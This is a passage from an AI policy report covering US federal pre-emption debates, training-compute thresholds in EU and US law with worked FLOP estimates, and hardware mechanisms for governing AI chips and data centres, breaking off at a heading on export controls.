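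Nobody can measure such a risk to within a factor of ten, so an assessor could in good faith estimate a company's risk at 0.5% and approve it when the true figure was 5%. Comparisons may be more reliable than absolute numbers, since experts who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree that one training method is safer than another. Until assessors have a record of accurate estimates, limits on compute or on the age of models look easier to defend, because a company and its auditor can agree on whether the company has kept to them.

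### Pre-emption

Both House proposals would pre-empt some state law. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that this would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that its pre-emption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

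The narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim it at the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and their protections for children. California's case against OpenAI could therefore probably continue.

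ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the pre-emption, and pointed out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. In this respect the bill is weaker than the June draft, which the sponsors had said would create whistleblower protections. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

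Supporters of pre-emption want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. State laws on frontier safety are fairly similar so far, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The argument is stronger for the future, when 50 legislatures could each require different tests. Opponents can reply that Congress might displace the state laws and then fail to update its own for a decade. A compromise is possible, since ARI itself accepts narrow and conditional pre-emption as part of a serious federal framework.

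President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws can't repeal them. It relies on Justice Department lawsuits, which judges will decide. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and colleagues have introduced a bill to repeal the order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*). Opposition among Republicans also defeated an attempt in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws in 2025, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

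### Congress runs out of time

On 21 July, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). Cruz had planned a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess but cancelled it to focus on child safety. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At about the same time, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators were divided over how far to go.

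Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Control will also change, and the new leaders and committee chairs may schedule bills that their predecessors would not. But Trump remains president and has promised not to support calls for guardrails, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill will probably become law only if the president changes course or an incident is bad enough to produce that majority.

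The FRONTIER Act went from draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, so Congress can write legislation quickly, and it can borrow tested wording from the state laws. Most of the delay comes from disagreement about pre-emption and how much power officials should have, which better drafting won't settle.

### Industry influence

AI companies are spending more to shape these rules. Anthropic spent a company record of $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI also set a company record, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Both companies and Meta also spend money on political campaigns over AI rules, according to *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026). In June, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists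 from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

None of this proves that lobbying changed a particular clause, and the companies don't all want the same thing. The clearest hint of direct influence is a report by the news site Punchbowl, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate agreement on hold. If the report is right, senators were waiting for the consent of a company they meant to regulate, whether Anthropic wanted a stricter bill or a looser one.

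Developers could still have influence after a law passes, because they would hire their own verifiers. To limit this, the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to disclose its funding sources. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a good reason to report problems in writing. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main deterrent to lax verification has to be the threat of losing the licence.

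### Too few experts and too much discretion

The government needs people who can tell a good verifier from a bad one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and would then have to find that every part of an applicant's plan was adequate. ARI argues that an independent private market for verification doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually. This would avoid relying on untested companies but require even more public experts at the start. Warner's July bill would use the NSA, which already employs many security specialists, though they would help less with biological weapons or misalignment. Checking limits on compute shares takes fewer rare skills, since much of the work resembles accounting.

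Officials can also misuse these powers, for instance by punishing or favoring companies according to their relations with the president. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had been unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)).

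A statute could reduce arbitrary power as well as create it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Written reasons, expiry dates and court review would make a politically motivated order harder to sustain, but would not rule one out. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. Even a provisional order that a court later overturned could make a company miss an important launch.

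### Britain's different order

In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international compact on human control of AI. He indicated that agreement on principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

This order makes more sense for Britain than for the United States. The leading developers are American or, like London-based Google DeepMind, belong to an American company, so a strict British law might mostly delay the release of models in Britain. But a country that asks others to accept binding checks is more convincing if it has accepted some itself, and a domestic bill could create the legal powers and expert staff that an agreement would later need. Until Parliament passes one, Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it.

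## Training-compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and most legislators have done so by the amount of compute used in training. Such a threshold can be a filter, above which developers take on extra duties such as assessing the model's risks, or a ceiling, which nobody may cross. The training-compute thresholds in American and European law are all filters. Ceilings exist only in proposals, such as the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, which would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

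A misplaced compute threshold does more harm as a ceiling than as a filter. A filter that covers a harmless model causes the developer some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a ceiling stops anyone from building the model at all. If a dangerous model falls below a filter, a regulator may still hear of it through an incident report, but a ceiling's only purpose is to stop such models from being built, and one set too high doesn't do that.

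### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Training a model takes C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) it processes in training. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

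The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but well below California's 10²⁶. Meta would have had to stop training at about 4.1 trillion tokens to keep a model of this size under the EU's threshold, and to train on more than 41 trillion to exceed California's.

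An inspector could check the figure against hardware records. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16,000 H100s would take about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the records showed that such a cluster had been running for five months, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else it had been used for.

For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

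### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | The developer had to report to the federal government |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 | The company counts as a frontier developer; most duties also depend on its revenue |
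| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Bill before Congress | The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders |

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to make it.

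The American executive order also required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast enough connections between the chips (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The order's threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. The first model to cross it, by Epoch AI's estimates, was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

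The EU's lower threshold covered the best models from the start, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act the following month, partly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025). In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP.

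Epoch AI's list of named models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and another 22 models might belong on it. Only two entries have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. The true number above 10²⁶ was probably higher, because eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. Grok 4 came later, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

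Forecasts suggest that both groups are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one, so a regulator that counted each released version separately would have more models to oversee.

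### Measuring compute, and knowing it early

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute is the best first filter available because it rises with capability and risk, and because regulators can measure it, learn it early and have outsiders check it. They didn't want it to determine by itself what precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the developer Cohere, argued the same year that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Neither side thinks compute measures danger well, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter.

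Developers can measure their own compute accurately, since they plan and pay for it. Agreeing on what to count is harder. The recitals of the EU AI Act (its introductory explanations) include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53 counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ with the synthetic data and 9 × 10²⁵ without it, so the model might fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ even though it would exceed that figure under the European way of counting.

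Training compute is even harder to check from outside. According to Ansari, the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a test of the method, the estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Estimates like this are accurate enough to help regulators decide which developers to question, but not to justify a fine.

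Self-reporting can also leave a regulator unsure who is covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and warn of "widespread null compliance". If a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law. Compute use at least leaves a second set of records, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies that bill them for the time.

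The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows its compute budget months before the model exists. Nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists, and Belfield points out that by then someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training.

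Post-training weakens this advantage, because a developer can keep adding compute after release. If a model has used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by its release and the developer adds 10²⁵ a month in reinforcement learning, it will reach the 10²⁶ threshold after two months, when millions of people may already be using it. A forecast made before pre-training would include this added compute only if the developer had already planned the later training.

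### How well compute tracks capability

More training compute produces more capable models on average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into one capability score and finds that the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Its central estimates are that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points and that better algorithms add about 0.30 points a year even if compute stays the same.

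Because of those two numbers, the comparison works well for models of the same age but badly for models several years apart. A model from 2028 could match one from 2026 with far less compute. Some developers also have better methods than others. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

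Comparing models by training compute also fails across different kinds of model. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found no image generator trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, even among the best. The 2023 executive order allowed for such differences by setting a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Other specialised models with dangerous uses might need their own thresholds.

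Even where compute predicts capability, it is a weak predictor of harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. Two models trained with identical compute could have very different effects if one stayed inside a company and anyone could download the other.

A developer can also train a model just below the threshold. On the central estimates of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model trained with 95% of the threshold compute would trail one trained at the threshold by only about 11 days of algorithmic progress. If the duties above the threshold are expensive, a developer could avoid them this way and lose almost no capability.

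### Which developers end up above the line

At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $94 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $9 million. These figures exclude the experiments that come before the run. A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore still excludes nearly every start-up and university, but medium-sized companies can afford a run of 10²⁵. Epoch AI lists Mistral, Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco among the developers of models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

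This is one reason France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. They wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small developers. At the present rate of improvement, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $13 million in five years. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it affected only a few systems, but no current law raises it automatically.

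Excluding small developers also has a drawback. DeepSeek-V3 stayed below the thresholds in both Europe and California, although DeepSeek was competing with the leading American companies. A threshold therefore rewards efficiency, which helps careful start-ups but equally helps a developer that has found a way to build something dangerous with little compute.

### Better algorithms

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for it by r every year. The time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough is:

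years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

With r = 3, that is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. After that, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would no longer stop anyone from reaching the ability.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from 2024 research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold, which rises to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40, when only the models with the best algorithms are included. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

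| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The sixfold figure is a reasonable central guess, but it may not apply to every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many gains depend on scale. Its extrapolation suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from the adoption of transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped large training runs much more than small ones.

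If this result holds, a developer with little compute benefits less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and a low compute ceiling would lose its effect more slowly. Some measured progress may also come from growing compute budgets rather than new discoveries, so a ceiling that stopped budgets from growing could slow that progress. But the evidence covers only pre-training up to 2023, and reasoning models have since changed how developers use compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that AI systems that do AI research could push the rate of progress well above any historical rate.

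Cheaper chips add to the effect. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing per dollar rises 49%, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. An ability that needs a $94 million training run today would cost about $1 million in three years. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping frontier development, concludes that compute limits would eventually have to be combined with limits on research. If a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing compute would probably be infeasible.

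### Compute that the count leaves out

Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each problem, trying many answers and choosing the best. No current training-compute threshold counts the compute this uses, so it doesn't change the model's legal status. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. Llama 3.1 would therefore have to generate about 47 trillion tokens before its inference compute matched its training compute, and a popular model may well generate more than that.

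Inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if a model answers in one pass but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or sample many answers. These numbers are illustrative, but the direction is right, and nobody has shown where the trade-off stops. Barnett points out, however, that if a dangerous level of inference takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters, which a government could monitor separately.

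Legislators could count inference too, but customers do much of it, so a model could be classed as a frontier model because it was popular, or because one customer ran it for a week on a difficult problem. A rule about what happens in large data centres would work better than a lifetime compute total for each model.

Developers can also get around a training threshold by building on existing models. Ansari lists three ways to do this, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model without retraining it from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers. If training the large model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and training the small one took 5 × 10²⁴, the small model would be below every threshold in force, even though much of its ability came from the large model. The EU would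 count the compute used to generate the answers, but probably not the compute used to train the large model.

The Commission generally presumes that a company has made a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the 10²⁵ threshold to modify the model without triggering the presumption. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach a third, and admitted that the rule is hard to apply when nobody has published the original model's training compute.

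*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, another study for the Commission, considers measuring how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. This is closer to what regulators care about than the amount of fine-tuning, since a small amount can remove a model's safeguards while a large amount may only teach it another language. But it requires testing both models, and the result depends on the test questions.

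### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

People who want lighter regulation and people who want more have both criticised the thresholds. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the EU's one-dimensional compute thresholds a significant departure from technology neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a system does regardless of how it was built. Any replacement has to meet the three tests that Bommasani and colleagues suggest: it must be known early enough, measurable and open to outside checks.

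| Trigger | When the developer knows | Who else can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training | The owner of the chips | Efficient models and heavy inference |
| Company revenue | After the financial year | Accountants and tax officials | Rich laboratories that sell little |
| Spending on AI | When it sets the budget | Accountants, if the books separate AI from other work | Cheap copies of expensive models |
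| Measured capability | After training | Testers with access to the model | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Hardly anyone, for open-weight models | Models that a company uses only internally |

A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's AI is. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had few employees by ordinary business standards, while a bank or car maker that is only experimenting with AI would be covered immediately.

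Spending comes closer to what frontier developers have in common. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. On the assumptions above, $100 million now buys about 10²⁶ FLOP, and it will buy about 7 × 10²⁶ in five years if chips keep improving at the present rate. The compute allowed under a dollar threshold therefore rises without new legislation. That suits a filter meant to exempt smaller companies, but it would make the threshold a poor ceiling on the size of training runs.

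Senator Warner's July bill would use measured capability, which fits the purpose of safety rules best because it targets the danger itself. But test results come only after training, and developers and regulators would have to agree on which tests to trust. Developers would also have a reason not to look hard for abilities that bring new duties, so outsiders would have to run or at least check the tests.

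A rule can also apply to the company as a whole. The FRONTIER Act's audit duties come close to this, because they depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI over three years. Such a rule could cover experiments, internal models and inference as well as the final training run, and a developer couldn't escape it by training several models just under a compute threshold. But it would miss a small company that distilled or stole a powerful model, and it might burden a large company over models that pose little danger.

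### Moving the threshold

A filter for the most advanced models has to rise over time, because the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year and a fixed threshold would cover more models each year. A ceiling meant to prevent a particular ability has to fall, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that ability. A filter meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability has to fall for the same reason.

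Raising the EU's 2023 threshold fivefold a year for three years would give about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026, so the rule might cover no known model. Lowering it threefold a year over the same period would give about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models had already passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so the lower threshold would probably cover hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier.

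A formula that updates the threshold automatically is risky if it extrapolates a trend that may change. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews by regulators and expert groups, and according to Ansari they favour raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for now. The European Commission can change the number without a new act of the European Parliament, but it has no set schedule or formula for doing so. In California, a state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Commission can act faster than California, but its process gives companies less certainty about which rules will apply to a model they are planning.

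A definition can also adjust as the field advances without using a compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This keeps the group small, but a model would stop qualifying once newer models were far enough ahead, even if it remained just as dangerous. Whether a developer was covered would also depend on what its competitors released, which it couldn't know when it planned its training run.

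### Combining triggers

A law that covers only models meeting both of two conditions burdens fewer harmless models, but misses more dangerous ones, than a law that covers models meeting either condition.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that have a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue condition protects start-ups with one expensive model, but it also delays coverage of companies that grow quickly. A company with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not face these duties until 2028, even if it released one of the world's most powerful models in early 2027.

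The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. These powers could bring in an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. But a developer below the threshold can't be sure it is exempt, and the Commission needs experts who can identify a dangerous model before it spreads.

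Bommasani and colleagues think that compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter before closer scrutiny. Suppose developers release 100 models, ten of them dangerous. Forty exceed the compute threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testing those 40 could spare many harmless models the heavier duties, but nobody would test the two dangerous models below the threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch them, but it would mean testing perhaps 30 more models.

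A low threshold would burden developers less if it required only a short notice stating the expected compute and the model's purpose. The regulator could then use test results to decide which developers take on more expensive duties. Algorithmic progress would matter less because the low threshold would still cover some models trained with less compute than today's frontier models, and the government could raise the threshold for the expensive duties without losing the early warning that notices provide. The regulator would still have to choose which of the many notified models to test, and a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to file a notice.

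## Control over AI chips and data centres

A developer can keep quiet about a training run, but it can't train a frontier model without thousands of chips, and it has to get them from somebody. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the standard statement of the case for governing compute in 2024. They named four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models:

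- It is detectable, because large clusters fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed and running time.
- It comes from a very concentrated supply chain.

All four are matters of degree. A hundred chips can be hard to detect because they fit in an ordinary server room. Excluding a buyer works only while the buyer has no other supplier, so it will get harder if Chinese manufacturers catch up. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for.

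### Denial, knowledge and conditions

A government may want to keep chips away from someone, to know where chips are and who uses them, or to allow their use only on conditions such as passing a safety test. People often confuse these aims because one measure can serve several of them. For example, a location check can help catch smugglers and can also reassure a treaty inspector that a declared data centre still has its chips.

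An American ban on selling chips to China can't replace voluntary pledges, because it places no safety duty on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their models mostly on hardware in the United States. To reach them, a government would have to set conditions at home. Belfield suggests allowing companies to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run only if they submit to oversight. None of the American or European frontier AI laws in force sets such a condition.

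Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. The main ones compare as follows.

| Mechanism | What somebody must build | Who would run it | Readiness in 2026 | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Licensing rules and customs enforcement | The exporting government, with sellers checking buyers | In use since 2022 | Where a chip goes after the sale |
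| Chip register | An identity number for each chip and a record of every transfer | A government or international agency | Near-term | What a chip is computing |
| Location check | A protected key in each chip and a network of servers | The chip maker or a regulator | Near-term in software; stronger versions need research | Who is using the chip from a distance |
| Cloud identity checks and reports | Customer checks and a common reporting format | Cloud companies, reporting to a government | Usage records exist now; identity checks are near-term | Anything on privately owned clusters |
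| Renewable licence | A circuit that stops or slows a chip without current permission | A regulator or a group of governments | Needs research | Whether permitted work is safe |
| On-chip meter or limit | A tamper-resistant counter or a second processor | The chip maker, under a regulator's rules | Needs research | Whether the operations it counts are dangerous |

### Registers of chips and clusters

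A chip register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Registering chips at the factory is manageable because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023.

Belfield would add random audits. If 1% of a company's 10,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is gone. Audits can therefore be fairly cheap, as long as the company can't predict which chips the inspector will pick. But the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would enter the register only if their owners declared them or their sellers handed over old records.

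A government can also register whole clusters. The 2023 American executive order required companies to report clusters above a threshold equal to about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. Ansari regards the order as proof that such reporting is administratively possible, though President Trump revoked it before anyone could learn how accurately companies with something to hide would report.

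### Checking where a chip is

The most practical location check relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip's reply arrives 4 milliseconds after a server sends it a request, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server there, so it couldn't appear to be in Singapore. An owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip appear further away.

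Signals travel more slowly through real networks than light does in a vacuum, so chips look further away than they are even when nobody is cheating. The servers therefore have to be reasonably close to the chips. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that building and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has protected hardware that could hold the key.

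The check locates the key rather than the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. It also can't detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia stays at its declared location when a Chinese company rents it.

### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies can fill part of this gap because they know whose account is using the chips. They already record the type and number of chips, the hours, the network traffic and often the power draw for billing and fraud detection. With identity checks like those at a bank, they would also learn who really owns the customer and what the customer says it is using the chips for. A provider could then suspend a customer that broke the rules, as cloud companies already do for other reasons.

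One proposal would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 47 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, so a warning at half that threshold would come after about 23 million. A customer that divided the work equally among three providers would not trigger a warning at any of them. The providers would have to pool their records to detect the full run, and a customer could still move to a country that doesn't require such records.

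Software can also analyse power use, memory traffic and processor activity to guess whether a customer is training a model. In cooperative settings, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If training is rare, however, many of their alarms could still be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would find 95 of the training runs but also flag 45 other jobs, so about a third of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers perform when customers try to disguise their work.

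For data centres that no cloud company runs, Belfield describes a check that reveals even less about the work. An auditor sends a computational challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn anything about what it is computing.

### Licences and meters inside the chip

Some proposals would enforce the rules through the chip itself, which would work normally only while it had a current, digitally signed licence. In a design described by researchers at RAND, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence runs out. With 30-day licences, a smuggled chip would become nearly useless within a month of the regulator refusing to renew its licence. Part of the idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

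A meter would count operations and could stop the chip at a set total. Ansari compares three designs:

- Petrie proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to switch off a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. There is a lot of redundancy, but no single protective shell.
- A "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed case and inspect everything going into and out of the AI chip. A case is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
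- A regulator could use the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and their owners can reach them through the chip's own software.

Another idea is to limit how fast chips can communicate outside an approved group, so that nobody could combine them into a cluster big enough for frontier training. Ansari considers this speculative. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far below the frontier, but their training suggests that such limits would become less effective.

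These mechanisms would take years to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread widely. If work began now, governments could rely on the result somewhere between 2032 and 2034. Rapid growth would help a little, because if sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the change will make up only about a sixth of the total two years later. But the old chips will be just as powerful, and a dangerous ability may require fewer of them by then.

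Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms that would help treaties most are the least mature. Hardware that shows whether somebody has tampered with it is a more modest goal than hardware nobody can break, and it is closer to what nuclear inspectors rely on. Export controls need no new hardware, and they are the only one of these mechanisms that a government has used on a large scale for years.

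### American export controls at the end of 2026

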